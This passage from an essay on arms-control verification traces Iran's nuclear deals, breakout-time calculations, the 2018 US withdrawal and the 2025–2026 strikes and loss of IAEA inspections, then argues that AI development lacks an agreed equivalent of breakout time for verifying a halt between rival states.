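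Iran also had to get rid of its most worrying material, a stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. It diluted some and converted the rest into a form that is harder to enrich further. The stock of gas at that level fell from 209.1 kilograms to 38.4 within months, according to IAEA findings published by Iran Watch. Iran installed no more centrifuges of its main types in its production halls.

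The agreement took effect after 57 days because the governments were still negotiating how to carry it out. Iran kept producing 20 percent gas during the wait, and its stock grew by about 13 kilograms. The governments did not ask the IAEA to monitor the deal until January 13, a week before it took effect (IAEA 2014). Inspectors already in Iran could still report on the first day. They began visiting both enrichment plants daily and gained access to the centrifuge workshops. SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* describes a separate agreement in which Iran promised to help the IAEA resolve questions about Iran's past work.

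In return, Iran got some sanctions relief and $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue. The money arrived in installments, some of which depended on the IAEA confirming that the dilution was on schedule. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, so Iran still had a strong reason to negotiate a full deal.

The interim agreement was meant to last six months, but the parties extended it, first to November 2014, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014), and then several more times. It lasted almost two years and led to a stronger agreement, the full deal, which replaced it on January 16, 2016.

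### Breakout time

The negotiators could compare possible terms using a common measure, breakout time, which is the estimated time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA's benchmark for that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, with *T* kilograms of waste left over, takes

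*P*·V(*p*) + *T*·V(*t*) − *F*·V(*f*)

units, where *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Dividing the result by what the centrifuges can do in a year gives the breakout time.

The table below applies the formula to 5,060 of Iran's basic centrifuges, at about 0.9 units a year each, with waste containing 0.3, 0.7 and 20 percent uranium-235 respectively. The results leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines.

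| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 percent) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.5 percent | 890 kg | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 49 kg | 60 units | 5 days |

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a limit on centrifuges does little good without a limit on the stock of enriched uranium.

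The 2015 deal limited both. For ten years, Iran could run only 5,060 basic centrifuges. For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. That gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a quarter of the amount needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The formula gives similar figures. For example, about 10,000 running centrifuges fed with 3.5 percent uranium would need two months.

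Using this measure, the accusers could estimate that they had gained roughly nine or ten extra months to notice a violation and respond. Negotiators could also trade one limit for another, because both sides could calculate what each concession was worth. For example, Iran could keep more centrifuges if it kept less uranium.

Iran's accusers had already based threats on such numbers. In a 2012 speech at the UN, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. Analysts took the line to mean roughly 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, about enough for one weapon after further enrichment. Iran stayed below that amount, and Israel held off on attacking.

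Breakout time doesn't include the months or more that Iran would have needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. The estimates also assumed that Iran would use its known plants, where inspectors would notice quickly. For a suspected secret site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access, which is probably too little time to clean up a building where people have handled uranium.

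### The accuser leaves

Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and received relief from most nuclear sanctions. By 2018 IAEA inspectors were spending about 3,000 days a year in the country. They repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the main limits, except that its stock of heavy water slightly exceeded the limit twice in 2016.

President Trump nevertheless withdrew on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. A week earlier, Netanyahu had shown documents about Iran's nuclear weapons work before 2003, which Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. He argued that the deal was based on a lie.

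Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023 a Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

Iran reduced monitoring in steps as well. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates the end of Iran's extra monitoring commitments to February 23, 2021. Inspectors could still measure uranium at declared plants, so they could tell how much Iran had enriched. But they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, so they knew much less about how many Iran could install elsewhere.

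In the North Korean and Syrian cases, the main worry was that the accused would break its promises. In Iran's case, the United States left a deal that inspectors said Iran was keeping. The 2015 deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never approved as a treaty, so a new president could leave it on his own authority. Iran had protected itself against this by putting most of its removed centrifuges in monitored storage instead of destroying them. An accused state with advanced AI might likewise seal its chips but refuse to scrap them, fearing that the accuser's next election would bring in a government that left the deal.

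### Strikes, and what the inspectors lost

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations to declare nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Israel attacked the next day, while Iran was in talks with Washington, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the attacks began. Inspectors were due there on the day of the first attack but had to cancel, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and they still don't know exactly where the plant is.

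The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that before the strikes. At 49 kilograms a bomb, the stockpile was enough for nine weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Inspectors left Iran that month for their own safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo in September it agreed on terms for their return, but by mid-November it had done nothing to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors did return to many undamaged facilities that autumn, the IAEA (2025) told its board. On November 20 the board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day.

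In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 60 percent uranium. It asked for access, and Iran refused. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26 to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader and other senior officials.

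A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June that gave the two governments 60 days to settle the nuclear issue and sanctions. They soon contradicted each other about inspections. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while an Iranian diplomat said they could go only after a final deal, according to Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). Fighting resumed on July 8.

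As of late 2026, inspectors have almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites. They checked the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, in early June and mid-September, but they have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. At the IAEA board meeting on November 19, four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

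Iran says it will not discuss inspections while Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. After Washington offered up to $20 million for tips on the nuclear program, Iran also told the IAEA it was worried about keeping its information confidential. These positions would make sense for a state hiding uranium, but also for one that feared its answers would help someone choose targets.

### Did the halts work?

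Supporters of the 2015 deal say it worked until the United States left, and they have strong evidence for 2016 to 2019. Iran met the main limits for more than three years, including the first year after Trump's withdrawal, and enriched uranium to 60 percent only after the deal had broken down. The United States and Israel did not openly attack the nuclear sites while the deal was in force.

Critics reply that the halts only postponed the threat. Rouhani told Iranian officials that the calm created by the European talks had allowed Iran to finish its conversion plant at Isfahan. The 2015 deal let Iran keep its knowledge and many of its machines, and the ten-year cap on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026, about six weeks before the war. Iran quickly returned to enrichment after 2019, showing how easily it could reverse its concessions.

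The deal's critics are right that it delayed the threat without removing it. The strikes have also caused a delay, but its length is harder to judge. American estimates after June 2025 ranged from a few months to two years. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran may well be further from a bomb than it was that spring. But breakout time depends on a state's uranium and centrifuges, and the IAEA can no longer verify either. On the evidence so far, the deal was the better way to delay Iran, because its accusers could see how much delay they were getting.

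The most important halt may have been one that nobody monitored. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003, largely because of international pressure. In March 2025 they still believed Iran was not building a bomb. If they were right, inspectors were monitoring Iran's ability to make weapons, but only spies could hope to check its decision not to make them.

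### AI has no breakout time

A and B would lack a measure like the 28 kilograms of uranium that made the bargaining over Iran possible. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. It might be a model that can do nearly all AI research, or enough agents to speed up research tenfold, but experts disagree about how close either one is.

Chips could perhaps serve as the equivalent of centrifuges, but the amount of computing they would have to do is unknown. The separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium has not changed since 1945, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year. If B offered to switch off half its chips, one adviser could tell A's leaders that this would gain them two years and another that it would gain them two weeks, and the leaders would have no accepted formula for deciding between them.
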